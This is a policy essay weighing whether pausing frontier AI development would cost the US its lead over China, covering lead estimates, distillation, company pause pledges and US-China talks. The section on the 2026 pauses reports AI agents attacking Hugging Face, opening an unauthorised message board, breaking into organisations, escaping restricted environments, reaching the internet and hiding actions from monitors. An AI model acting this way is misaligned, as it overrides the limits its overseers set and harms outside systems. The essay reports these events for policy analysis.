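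For models that anyone can download, the lag is shorter than Epoch's seven-month average. The UK AI Security Institute estimated that the best of them were four to seven months behind in cyber capabilities, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. NDTV reports that the estimate was six to ten months for most of 2025. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that downloadable models had lagged by an average of four months in general capability since January. That figure covers models from every country, so it doesn't directly update the US-China average.

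These comparisons use release dates, but American companies often wait months to release their best models, so ChinaTalk adds two months to the American lead.

All these estimates measure how long ago American models had the abilities that Chinese models have now. How long the US could pause and stay ahead depends on how long China would need to reach today's American level. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* also draws this distinction. The two periods are equal only if both countries progress at the same speed. If Chinese developers are seven months behind but progress at three-quarters of the American speed, they need 7 ÷ 0.75, or about nine months, to reach today's American level.

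The gap between the US and China is much larger in computing power than in models. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) explains that chip controls affect a country's whole AI industry more than any one training run. A company short of chips can put most of them into one impressive model, leaving fewer for experiments and customers. So in the same year, the gap in scores can shrink while the lag in months stays about the same and the gap in computing power grows.

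### Chip controls, copying and theft

According to ChinaTalk, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, estimates that the top American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as their Chinese rivals, which should put them about 13 months ahead. IFP estimates that distillation lets the Chinese companies recover about 6.5 of those months, which leaves a lead close to the one that Epoch measures. The evidence on distillation is thin and comes partly from experiments that DeepSeek published with its R1 model.

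If IFP is right, chip controls account for a large part of the lead. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* disputes this, arguing that the gap shrank from 12–14 months to two or three while Washington was tightening its controls. That is a much smaller gap than Epoch and CAISI found, but the objection has some force, since the controls clearly haven't stopped China from building good models. The controls may still have had an effect, because Chinese developers might have caught up completely without them.

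Some of those models may also have depended on chips the controls were meant to keep from China. The White House said Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on banned American chips in Thailand, according to CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*. Chinese chips are improving, but Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes their software as unstable and poorly documented. Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for at least the next few years.

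Copying is easier to detect than to measure. In Senate testimony in April, Toner (2026), who heads a technology policy center at Georgetown University, cited Anthropic's report that Chinese companies had used 24,000 accounts to collect 16 million exchanges with its models. ChinaTalk reports that about 13 million of these came from a MiniMax campaign focused on coding. CNAS (2026) notes that a company can aim its questions at the skills it wants to copy.

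In *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be*, Beren (2026) thinks people exaggerate how much copying a model's answers helps. Copied answers are, on this view, a useful starting point for training but not the main source of Chinese progress, so cutting them off would not slow it much. Epoch AI argues that copying helps a company catch up but not overtake, because nobody can copy a model that doesn't exist yet.

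American companies now hide their models' full reasoning and look for suspicious accounts. Anthropic says early evidence suggests this has cut the data available to copiers by 90 to 99 percent, but it expects them to find ways around the defenses. ChinaTalk points out that a coding model's actions stay visible to the customer even when its reasoning doesn't. Followers also benefit from legal methods, such as buying training data months later for much less.

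Theft of a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, would be more sudden, because the thief would have the leader's model without having to train it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level security scale on which AI companies are at about level 2 or 3. Only level 5 protects against a determined attack by a powerful state. But stolen weights need chips to run on, so a country with a sixteenth of the computing power could run far fewer copies of the model.

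China's other strengths matter less over a period of months, and a short American slowdown would do little to change them. Qian examines three that people in Washington often mention: talent, electricity and data. Of 100 leading Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but it lacks the advanced chips to turn that into computing power. Both countries get most of their raw training text from the same internet.

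### What domestic safety rules would cost

In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (Astral Codex Ten, 2025), the blogger Scott Alexander estimates how safety rules would affect the American lead. He looked at California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a proposed federal bill. All three mainly require the largest companies to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers, test their models for catastrophic abilities and report the results.

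He starts from the budgets of two nonprofits that test models, and guesses that a large company would spend about $25 million on such tests. Training a future model might cost $25 billion or more, so testing would add about a thousandth to the cost. People at AI companies told him that staff time, complexity and delay would bring the total closer to 1 percent. He allows another 1 percent for the next round of rules, such as outside audits and chips that report their location. A tenfold American advantage in computing power would then shrink to about 9.8-fold.

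Alexander treats a tenfold advantage in computing power as a lead of one to two years. The table applies that conversion to larger costs and to chip sales. He cites an IFP calculation that selling China advanced American chips could leave the United States with only about twice as much computing power as China.

| Change | Advantage left, starting from 10 times | Lead lost |
|---|---|---|
| Rules add 2% to training costs | 9.8 times | 3–6 days |
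| Rules add 10% | 9.1 times | 15–30 days |
| Rules double training costs | 5 times | 4–7 months |
| Chip sales to China | 2 times | 8–17 months |

These figures leave out copying, which would shrink both the lead and the losses. IFP itself converts a 16-fold advantage into a 13-month lead, which is near the low end of Alexander's range.

His main conclusion holds up well for the laws he considered. Even if they reduced the lead by five times as much as he estimated, the loss would be weeks, much less than the loss from chip sales. So it is inconsistent to oppose such laws for fear of China while supporting selling advanced chips to Chinese companies, as he says some people do.

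The estimate is much less reliable for rules that make companies wait. A company with a larger budget can pay for extra tests, but money doesn't shorten a required wait. Suppose a law required companies to wait 14 days before using a new model to help build the next one, as Anthropic now does voluntarily. A company that produced three generations a year could lose up to six weeks of progress every year, however many chips it had. The loss would be smaller if researchers could do other useful work while they waited. A 2 percent increase in costs, by contrast, takes a few days off the lead once.

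Rules might also lengthen the lead. SB 53 requires companies to report how they protect unreleased model weights, and chips that report their location would be harder to smuggle. If better security prevented even one theft of a leading model, it could save months of lead and cause only days of delay. Alexander also thinks American rules could strengthen people in China who want their own government to take safety seriously.

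None of this covers a pause. Alexander says most people who favor a pause want it to be mutual. He also accepts that rules strict enough to slow American AI substantially could matter once China solves its chip shortage, probably in the 2030s.

### Could the winner dominate everyone else?

Seven months is a short lead by military standards. The argument that it could give a decisive strategic advantage relies on AI speeding up AI research. Suppose that AI systems become able to triple the speed of progress, and that the United States reaches this point seven months before China. By the time China gets there, the United States will have made progress that would have taken 21 months at the old speed, so the gap in capability will be three times as large as it would have been without the speedup.

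Computing power would add to this effect, because automated researchers run on chips. With 16 times as much computing power, the leader could run about 16 times as many copies of an equally good researcher. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* forecasts that the crucial period will be 2027 and 2028, while Chinese chipmakers are still catching up.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that being first would be enough for a decisive advantage. They think a country may need to be many levels ahead, for example at level 30 while its rival is at level 15. People who expect a decisive advantage seem to imagine a level of AI that lets its owner defeat anyone one level below. Progress may also get harder at the frontier while copying stays easy, which would make a lead of many levels difficult to gain.

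They also cite historical research by Ding and Dafoe, who think countries are unlikely to turn advances in AI into military dominance quickly. Armies need large numbers of weapons, and as long as robots remain much less capable than software, a country whose AI is brilliant at designing weapons still has to wait for factories to build them. A rival could use that time to steal the leader's models or sabotage its data centers. And if people lost control of a rapidly improving AI, no country would have the advantage.

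Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't regard any of these points as conclusive, since AI might help companies secure their models and automated research might run into fewer obstacles than they expect. Their arguments are strongest when the leader is only slightly ahead and improving at ordinary speed. They are weaker when the leader's progress speeds up many times over, because it might then get several years' worth of progress ahead before its rival could respond.

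Asia Society compares AI with the atomic bomb, on which the United States had a monopoly for only four years. That is much longer than seven months, yet the United States did not end up dominating the Soviet Union. But unlike the bomb, AI may help build better versions of itself. The comparison suggests that rivals will eventually catch up, but not that they will do so before the leader can use its advantage.

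A country could also lead in models and still benefit less from them than its rival. Alexander describes China's plan as staying a year or two behind in models while putting AI into factories, robots and weapons faster than the United States does. Anthropic's unfavorable scenario for 2028 makes a similar assumption. If faster deployment decides the contest, a pause in training would matter less than how quickly businesses and armies adopt the models they already have.

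A lead has some value even if it doesn't bring dominance. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* predicts that China will match Claude Mythos, Anthropic's model for finding software flaws, about six months after it appeared. Those months give American companies time to fix the flaws Mythos finds before a rival state has an equally good tool. If American developers paused, their head start with later tools would be shorter.

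### What a pause would do to a seven-month lead

Suppose that the United States leads China by seven months and that every leading American company stops building more capable models at the same time. If Chinese developers keep up their pace, the lead shrinks by a month for each month of the pause. If only one American company stopped, the others would keep the country's lead about where it was.

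A pause shortens the American lead by less if Chinese developers depend partly on American advances. By ChinaTalk's upper figure, they would be 14 months behind if they had no American advances to follow. Suppose that following the Americans always closes half of that gap, leaving Chinese developers seven months behind. During a three-month pause, their own work reduces the 14 months to 11, so the actual gap falls to 5.5 months. The United States therefore loses half a month of lead for each month of the pause.

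The table also shows how much AI would have to speed up research for the leader to dominate. It uses Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's example of a 15-level advantage and assumes that each level takes a month before the speedup. A seven-month lead is then enough if progress becomes about 2.1 times as fast (15 ÷ 7).

| Length of pause | US lead if China keeps its speed | Speed-up needed to dominate | US lead if China depends partly on US advances | Speed-up needed to dominate |
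|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 months | 2.1 times | 7 months | 2.1 times |
| Two weeks | 6.5 months | 2.3 times | About 6.8 months | 2.2 times |
| Three months | 4 months | 3.8 times | 5.5 months | 2.7 times |
| One year | China leads by 5 months | 3 times, for China | 1 month | 15 times |

David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, has said that because the United States is only six to nine months ahead, "every month counts". On these assumptions, a three-month pause takes away the United States' chance of dominance only if AI makes research between 2.1 and 3.8 times as fast. The United States could not have dominated anyway with a smaller speed-up, and still could after the pause with a larger one. China does not take the lead in either case.

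If the United States paused for a year and China kept its speed, China would be five months ahead and could dominate if AI tripled the speed of its research. If China depends on American advances, the United States would still be ahead after the pause, but by only a month. On that assumption, it could pause for 14 months before China drew level, which is within the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for.

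Chinese developers depend on American models, but they haven't finished learning from those already released, so they might keep nearly their full speed through a short pause and slow down only later. The size of the lead is also uncertain. If it is four months, the lowest that Epoch has recorded, and China keeps its speed, a three-month pause would leave one month. If ChinaTalk is right that unreleased models make the lead nine months, the same pause would leave six.

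How much someone thinks China relies on copying should therefore affect how much of the American lead they expect a pause to give up. If they believe that China owes half of its position to American advances, they should expect the loss to be about half as large as it first appears, whereas if they agree with Beren that copying matters little, they should expect nearly the full loss. Many people who want a crackdown on distillation also say that the United States must not slow down, but the more China depends on copying, the weaker that second claim becomes.

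A crackdown on copying could still make a later pause safer. If American companies blocked all copying and kept working until their lead grew to 14 months, a one-year pause would leave them two months ahead, even if China kept working at the same speed. A three-month pause would leave them 11 months ahead, which is more than their current lead.

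## What companies' pauses and pledges have shown

How far a pause sets a company back depends on how its rivals respond. They can match the pause, ignore it, or exploit it by speeding up and taking the paused company's customers and staff. AI companies have been promising to hold back since 2023, and two of them stopped some of their work in 2026, which provides a little evidence about which response to expect.

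### The 2023 open letter

In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking every AI developer to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Thousands of people signed it, including Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. They wanted the pause to include every important developer and be verifiable by outsiders, and asked governments to impose one if the companies didn't act quickly.

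No leading company announced a pause, and no government imposed one. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in April that the company wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't for some time, but he was correcting a claim in a draft of the letter rather than agreeing to its request. In July, Musk launched a new AI company, xAI.

No company released a model clearly stronger than GPT-4 during those six months either. Someone judging by releases alone could have concluded that the industry had paused, although several companies were working on models to overtake GPT-4.

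Because no company held back, the episode is no evidence of how rivals respond when one does. It suggests that an appeal to all companies at once, with no way to check or enforce compliance, may not persuade even one of them.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

That September, Anthropic made its own conditional promise in its first Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each level would require. If the safeguards weren't ready in time, Anthropic would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, 2026).

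Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), count 11 other companies that adopted frameworks similar to Anthropic's. They report that lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union built on these frameworks. This is the best evidence so far that one company's example can spread. But writing a framework slows a company down very little, and Anthropic never had to pause under its own.

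The promise also let Anthropic loosen its restrictions, at first only in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, in October 2024, let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to reach a dangerous level of capability without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

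In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the promise. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) attributes this to a collective-action problem, since overall risk depends on what every developer does. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research.

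Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had "not yet arisen", so the change was based on a forecast. The forecast is plausible, but a lone pause would not necessarily raise total risk. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, when one of two evenly matched rivals pauses, total risk rises only if the other's system is more than 1.6 times as dangerous.

An appendix on competitors sets out when Anthropic would still delay. Its commitments to delay apply only to models that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top research teams.

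| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| Anthropic is clearly ahead | Delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until its lead is gone |
| All competitors with such models, or about to have them, can make that argument | Delay until its own safety measures are at least as good |
| One competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
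| The race is close and some competitors are careless | No commitment to delay |

In the first row, Anthropic would use up its lead by delaying "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". The last row is an inference, because the appendix doesn't mention a close race with careless rivals. It is also the most important row, since Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

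Anthropic's old and new policies both depend on what rivals do, but Williams and Freund point out that the starting point has changed. Anthropic used to promise strong safeguards and reserve the right to weaken them if rivals didn't match them. Now it promises weaker ones and will strengthen them if rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. This matters in a stag hunt, where each side does best by copying the other, because two companies following the old policy would both start by holding back, while two following the new one could each wait for the other to go first.

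### The argument over dropping it

Holden Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic and led the development of the new policy, thinks unilateral commitments to pause were never a good idea. He had supported conditional pauses in 2023, though mainly as a step toward regulation. Some of the safeguards in the old policy could not be achieved in time. Protecting models from theft by the most capable states, for example, might have required a pause of several years.

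He also thinks the promise distorted Anthropic's judgment of risk. A company that has to stop once it declares a model dangerous has a strong reason not to call it dangerous. Under the new policy, Anthropic publishes regular reports on the overall risk from its models and can admit that the risk is high without having to stop.

Karnofsky expects that if Anthropic paused alone, some companies close behind it would treat the pause as an opportunity rather than a warning. He thought a lone pause in the political climate of early 2026 would have made Anthropic look alarmist and helped its rivals raise money and recruit. He adds that a proposal to slow down together is more credible from a company that is winning. He doesn't rule out pausing alone in the future, but he doubts that anyone can specify the right conditions for it in advance.

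Williams and Freund criticized the change at first but came to see it more favorably. They think Anthropic had three options: keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and use the escape clause, or drop it and explain why. They prefer the last, partly because they never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. But they warn that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. They also think a real pause would have been a much stronger warning to the public than a report in which a company admits to high risk and carries on.

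Mowshowitz agrees that admitting the truth was better than leaving a false promise in place, but he thinks Anthropic should face consequences for breaking it. He cites Oliver Habryka, a critic of the company, who says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them. People made career decisions on that understanding. Mowshowitz expects the reversal to make later agreements among companies and with governments harder, because others will trust such promises less.

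The reversal supports one prediction of people who think relative position matters most: competition can lead a company to abandon a promise to stop, even if its leaders take the danger seriously. It doesn't show that keeping the promise would have made the world less safe, because Anthropic dropped it before a pause could reveal how rivals would respond. Mowshowitz has said he will publicly admit he was wrong about Anthropic if it ever pauses for an extended period at significant cost.

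### The pauses of 2026

Less than six months later, OpenAI and Anthropic were pausing part of their work. In July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI traced the attack to an internal research model it had begun training in May or June. The agents had set up a message board even though OpenAI hadn't enabled communication between them in many of the training environments.

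OpenAI then stopped reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for doing tasks well, on its latest models intended for release. The two-week pause gave the company time to strengthen its defenses. It also cited concern that its models were nearing its threshold for critical hacking ability. OpenAI said some research continued during the pause, as did work on customer products.

The table compares this pause with the others that year. Anthropic described its August measures in a post on August 31, a month after disclosing that its models had broken into three real organizations during badly configured tests. Reuters reported the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra in September, citing the Wall Street Journal. The rivals' release dates come from reports by Hindustan Times, 9to5Mac, AFP, Reuters and 9to5Google.

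| Company | What stopped | For how long | Why | What rivals released or announced around then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks | The attack on Hugging Face and concern about hacking ability | Meta's Muse Glimmer and xAI's Grok 4.6 |
| Anthropic, August | Outside tests of hacking ability, and riskier reinforcement learning | Several weeks | Break-ins during earlier tests | Grok 4.6, then OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on September 3 |
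| OpenAI, September | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days | A research model got limited access to the internet | Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon |
| OpenAI, late September | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Shelved | In tests, the model didn't reliably stay within its authorized limits | Gemini 4 Argon |
| Anthropic, November | The main training run for its next flagship model | At least six weeks | The model and its safeguards didn't yet meet Anthropic's standards | Still under way in early December |

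Rivals kept releasing models, but a model released during a two-week pause was almost certainly in development long before it, so these releases don't show that rivals exploited the pauses. Rivals also had little chance to match the August pause, because OpenAI announced it only after the fact. The companies that paused did not fall visibly behind. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra about two weeks after announcing its pause, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 the day after describing its own.

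OpenAI's September pause improved its security. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on October 1.

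Outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research had also discovered a way for agents to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI said it had since fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators hadn't verified this. So even an 11-day pause can be long enough to find and repair faults in the systems that contain AI. Finding out whether a model has hidden goals is a different kind of problem, and the pause offers no evidence that it can be solved as quickly.

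The safeguards may set OpenAI back more than the pauses did. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that they add an average of 20 percent to the computing power needed for parts of training. Scott Alexander estimates that a tenfold advantage in computing power is worth one to two years. At that rate, a 20 percent increase across all training would shorten a company's lead by one to two months. The real loss is smaller because only parts of training are affected, but it could still exceed two weeks.

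Anthropic's November delay is the most informative case, because it was longer and no incident forced it. Amodei announced it 11 days after the company's shares began trading, when investors had strong reason to want faster progress. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had already moved from improving model capabilities to safety, security and compliance, and that more than 100 others were following. Anthropic had also fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities.

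If Anthropic's lead over its nearest American rival is three months, a six-week delay could use up half of it. The loss should be less than that, because Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research that will recover some of the time. Amodei said he would extend the delay if security hadn't improved enough by January. The delay is the closest Anthropic has come to the long, costly pause that Mowshowitz doubts it will make, but six weeks is short.

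### Agreement to slow down together

Many people inside the companies want to slow down but don't want their own company to do it alone. In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that automated AI research could push capabilities beyond people's ability to understand or control them, and said that each company and country faced intense competitive pressure not to slow down unilaterally.

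The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown. They didn't ask for an immediate pause. They included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan, who have far more influence over their companies' pace than most employees. If even they think competition limits what their companies can do, that is good evidence that the pressure is real, though executives also have an interest in blaming competition.

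After Amodei called for a slowdown on September 12, the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to match Anthropic's commitment to admit outside evaluators. Musk wrote that "Dario is right", the news agency ANI reported. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg was less enthusiastic. He implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary and pointed out that Meta had already delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat.

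The companies found it easier to agree on safety than to act on it. Huamani and Chan (2026) note in their Associated Press article, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, that the companies could in theory have slowed down at any time. They list competition, the pursuit of profit and President Trump's opposition as obstacles. According to Mowshowitz, the companies have only partly kept even their promise about evaluators, because those that let outsiders in still want to protect their intellectual property.

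On September 29, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a one-page voluntary agreement on safety policies. The companies agreed to monitor their models during training and use, set up internal teams to check the controls, hire outside auditors and have a committee of independent directors review the results. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal enforcement, though Trump called it "morally binding".

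The companies have since accepted some deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They agreed in December to hire an auditor and form an internal team by the end of the year. They are to have minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027. None of these steps limits how fast anyone develops AI. But the accord includes Meta, whose chief executive saw no need for an industry-wide slowdown. If companies later agreed to slow down, auditors could help check whether they were doing so.

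By the end of November, Congress had passed no law to slow AI development. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, reports a new round of appeals on November 30. Altman and OpenAI president Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far superintelligence could exceed human intelligence. Companies would prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a British call for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI.

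Amodei suggested that Congress require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. His company, Anthropic, has adopted a 14-day wait on its own, so the wait he suggested for all companies is four to six times as long. A company that produced three generations of models a year would spend between half and three-quarters of the year waiting, unless it could do other useful work during that time.

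A stag hunt would produce this gap, since a company in that position will accept much more restraint if its rivals have to accept it too. David Sacks, now co-chair of the president's science and technology council, has another explanation. He calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", because large companies can afford the fixed costs of complying and smaller ones can't. Both explanations could be true, but Sacks's is less convincing for the November delay, which slowed Anthropic and left its competitors free to continue.

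### What would separate the two views

Most of these pauses followed incidents, and all the training pauses were short and covered only part of the work. They show that a leading company can pause for a few weeks without collapsing or losing its place. They are very little evidence of what would happen in a six-month pause, because the different ways rivals might respond look almost the same over a few weeks.

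The table shows how much of a leader's advantage a rival would gain if the leader stopped completely and the rival stopped too, worked at half speed, carried on as before or worked 50 percent faster.

| Rival's response | Two-week pause | Six-week pause | Six-month pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops too | None | None | None |
| Works at half speed | 1 week | 3 weeks | 3 months |
| Keeps its speed | 2 weeks | 6 weeks | 6 months |
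| Works 50% faster | 3 weeks | 9 weeks | 9 months |

After a two-week pause, a company's lead would differ by only a week depending on whether its rival had ignored the pause or exploited it. Estimates of a lead are far too rough to detect that difference, since different tests can put the same model two months or eight months behind. After a six-month pause, the difference would be three months, which repeated tests might detect.

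The most useful evidence would therefore come from a leading company that announced in advance that it would pause for about six months and let outsiders verify the pause. Evaluators would need to know how fast its rivals had been progressing before the pause and how carefully they had been testing their models. Evaluators could then record when a rival passed the paused company's most capable model and how safe the rival's model was.

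If a leading company paused and its rivals slowed down, or surpassed its existing model on their earlier schedule with the same care as before, the company would lose ground without making its rivals more dangerous. Any safety improvement in its next model would then reduce total risk, provided that model still mattered once a rival was ahead. If rivals instead sped up or cut their testing to take the lead, and the first model to surpass the leader's was more dangerous than the one the leader would have built, the pause would have increased risk, as its critics fear.

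An early sign may come in January. If Anthropic's security still falls short then, Amodei will have to decide whether to keep his promise to extend the delay, and OpenAI and Google will have to decide whether to hold back their own next training runs or use the extra time to get ahead.

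## Whether the United States and China could restrain themselves together

Even if every American company paused, Chinese developers could carry on. The effect of an American slowdown therefore depends partly on how China responds, and on whether the two governments could agree on limits and verify each other's compliance.

### How China read the calls to slow down

Many people in China saw the American calls to slow down as the leader's attempt to protect its position. Exame (2026) collected reactions from engineers and researchers at Chinese AI companies. Zhang Xuanming, who works on Alibaba's Qwen models, wrote on September 11, the day before Amodei's essay appeared, that a pause is manageable for people who already have resources but not for people still building their careers. He thought a general pause could shut newer companies out of frontier AI before they had a chance to compete.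 Ronny He, an engineer at MiniMax, asked why the same people always get to define the game and change its rules.

State media were harsher. The Global Times accused Amodei of proposing a silent cold war over AI that would shut China out of global governance. In the same newspaper, Qi quotes telecom industry expert Ma Jihua, who predicted that no AI company would really slow down: "They all want others to slow down while they keep running." Li Yong of the China Association of International Trade called the safety warnings a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments hadn't yet given them an overwhelming edge.

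Amodei had given these critics some grounds for suspicion. He wrote that tighter chip controls and measures against copying and theft would slow China enough to widen the American lead significantly over the next three to five years. But Zhang objects to a pause by everyone, which would preserve the existing ranking. A pause by American companies alone would let Chinese companies catch up.

Ma's prediction also looks wrong, since Anthropic delayed its main training run in November without waiting for any Chinese company to do the same. The Chinese reactions came two months earlier, in response to essays and posts, so they are weak evidence of how China would respond to an actual slowdown.

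### What Chinese officials say about the danger

Chinese officials describe AI as both a contest and a shared danger. In a September article, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, called it the main arena of superpower rivalry but also asked for strong safety frameworks and global governance. Asked about the American calls to slow down, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun criticized "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" and said all parties should promote open and inclusive development.

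In November, Xi Jinping told Trump that their countries should cooperate to prevent AI's security risks and keep people in control of the technology. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites Xinhua, China's state news agency, for the remark.

China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee first issued in 2024, is more specific. Its list of risks includes AI systems that acquire outside resources, copy themselves and try to seize control from people. Loss of control is therefore an official concern in China, at least on paper, but none of these statements commits China to slowing down.

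China may expect the United States to relax export controls in return for any serious limit on AI. On November 13, Foreign Minister Wang Yi called for more dialogue with the United States on AI and opposed turning technology into a matter of security and politics, according to VOV's *Trung Quốc lại kêu gọi Mỹ tăng cường hợp tác AI* (2026). His statement sounds like a request for fewer export controls.

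### Is China racing to build general AI?

Some Chinese companies want to build very advanced AI quickly. Exame reports that Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, raised 33.5 billion yuan (about $5 billion) in September and will spend 60 percent of it on its next generation of models and on a system that can train itself. The same month, Zhou Bowen, the head of the Shanghai AI Lab, and engineers from ByteDance set out a five-stage path to systems that improve their own code. Americans who fear a sudden Chinese breakthrough worry most about this kind of work.

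The Chinese government's published plans give more attention to using AI than to building AGI. The "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for adoption of AI agents and smart devices to pass 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. China can meet these targets with ordinary models, without building AGI.

China's chip purchases are harder to interpret. In November, Bessent said that Chinese customers had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced they could buy with a license. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports his explanation that China is trying to build its own chip industry and is probably many years behind. A government that expected superintelligence to arrive within two years and decide everything would probably want every chip it could get, but one that expected a longer contest might accept a slower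 start to avoid depending on American suppliers.

The evidence best supports the view that several Chinese companies are pursuing general AI while the government gives priority to using AI and making its own chips. If that is right, Beijing would give up less by agreeing to limit self-improving AI than a government racing for superintelligence would, though the agreement would have to restrain companies such as Z.ai. The Chinese government's priorities could also change. Trump told reporters in September that whoever wins with AI wins everything, and if Chinese leaders come to believe that, they will have a reason to race.

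### The talks of 2026

The two governments held their first dialogue on AI in September, as part of trade negotiations in the United States, China's Commerce Ministry announced (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Vice Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side and Bessent the American one.

Trump and Xi then met in Washington and agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents and to continue the dialogue, with the next exchange in November. The two governments give similar accounts but use different names for the dialogue. The Chinese Foreign Ministry calls it the China-US AI Dialogue, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The White House calls it the Super Intelligence Dialogue and said the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI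 safety channel*.

The meaning of "superintelligence" would matter if the United States and China wrote a limit on it into a treaty. Trump's officials use "super intelligence" for AI in general, while researchers use it for systems far beyond human ability. Depending on the definition, a ban could cover almost all of today's AI or none of it.

The September announcement left most practical questions open. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the White House gave no date for opening the channel and didn't specify which incidents would justify using it or what information each side would share. In a November 10 speech quoted in Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release.

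Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the meeting contains this agreement. The Chinese Foreign Ministry mentioned human control of AI but no specific military limits, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, which also raises the question of whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance.

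Xi and President Biden set a narrower precedent in November 2024, when they agreed that humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Shenzhen understanding covers more kinds of operation but rests on one official's account of a conversation.

The leaders' meeting was separate from the AI dialogue, which the two governments had scheduled for November 27, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. It is unclear whether that round took place.

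### What an incident channel would need

A channel for communicating about AI incidents is useful even between countries that are racing. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article quoted by The Straits Times, Christopher LaRoche imagines AI agents getting into sensitive Chinese or American infrastructure. It is unclear how either government would now convince the other that such a breach wasn't a deliberate attack.

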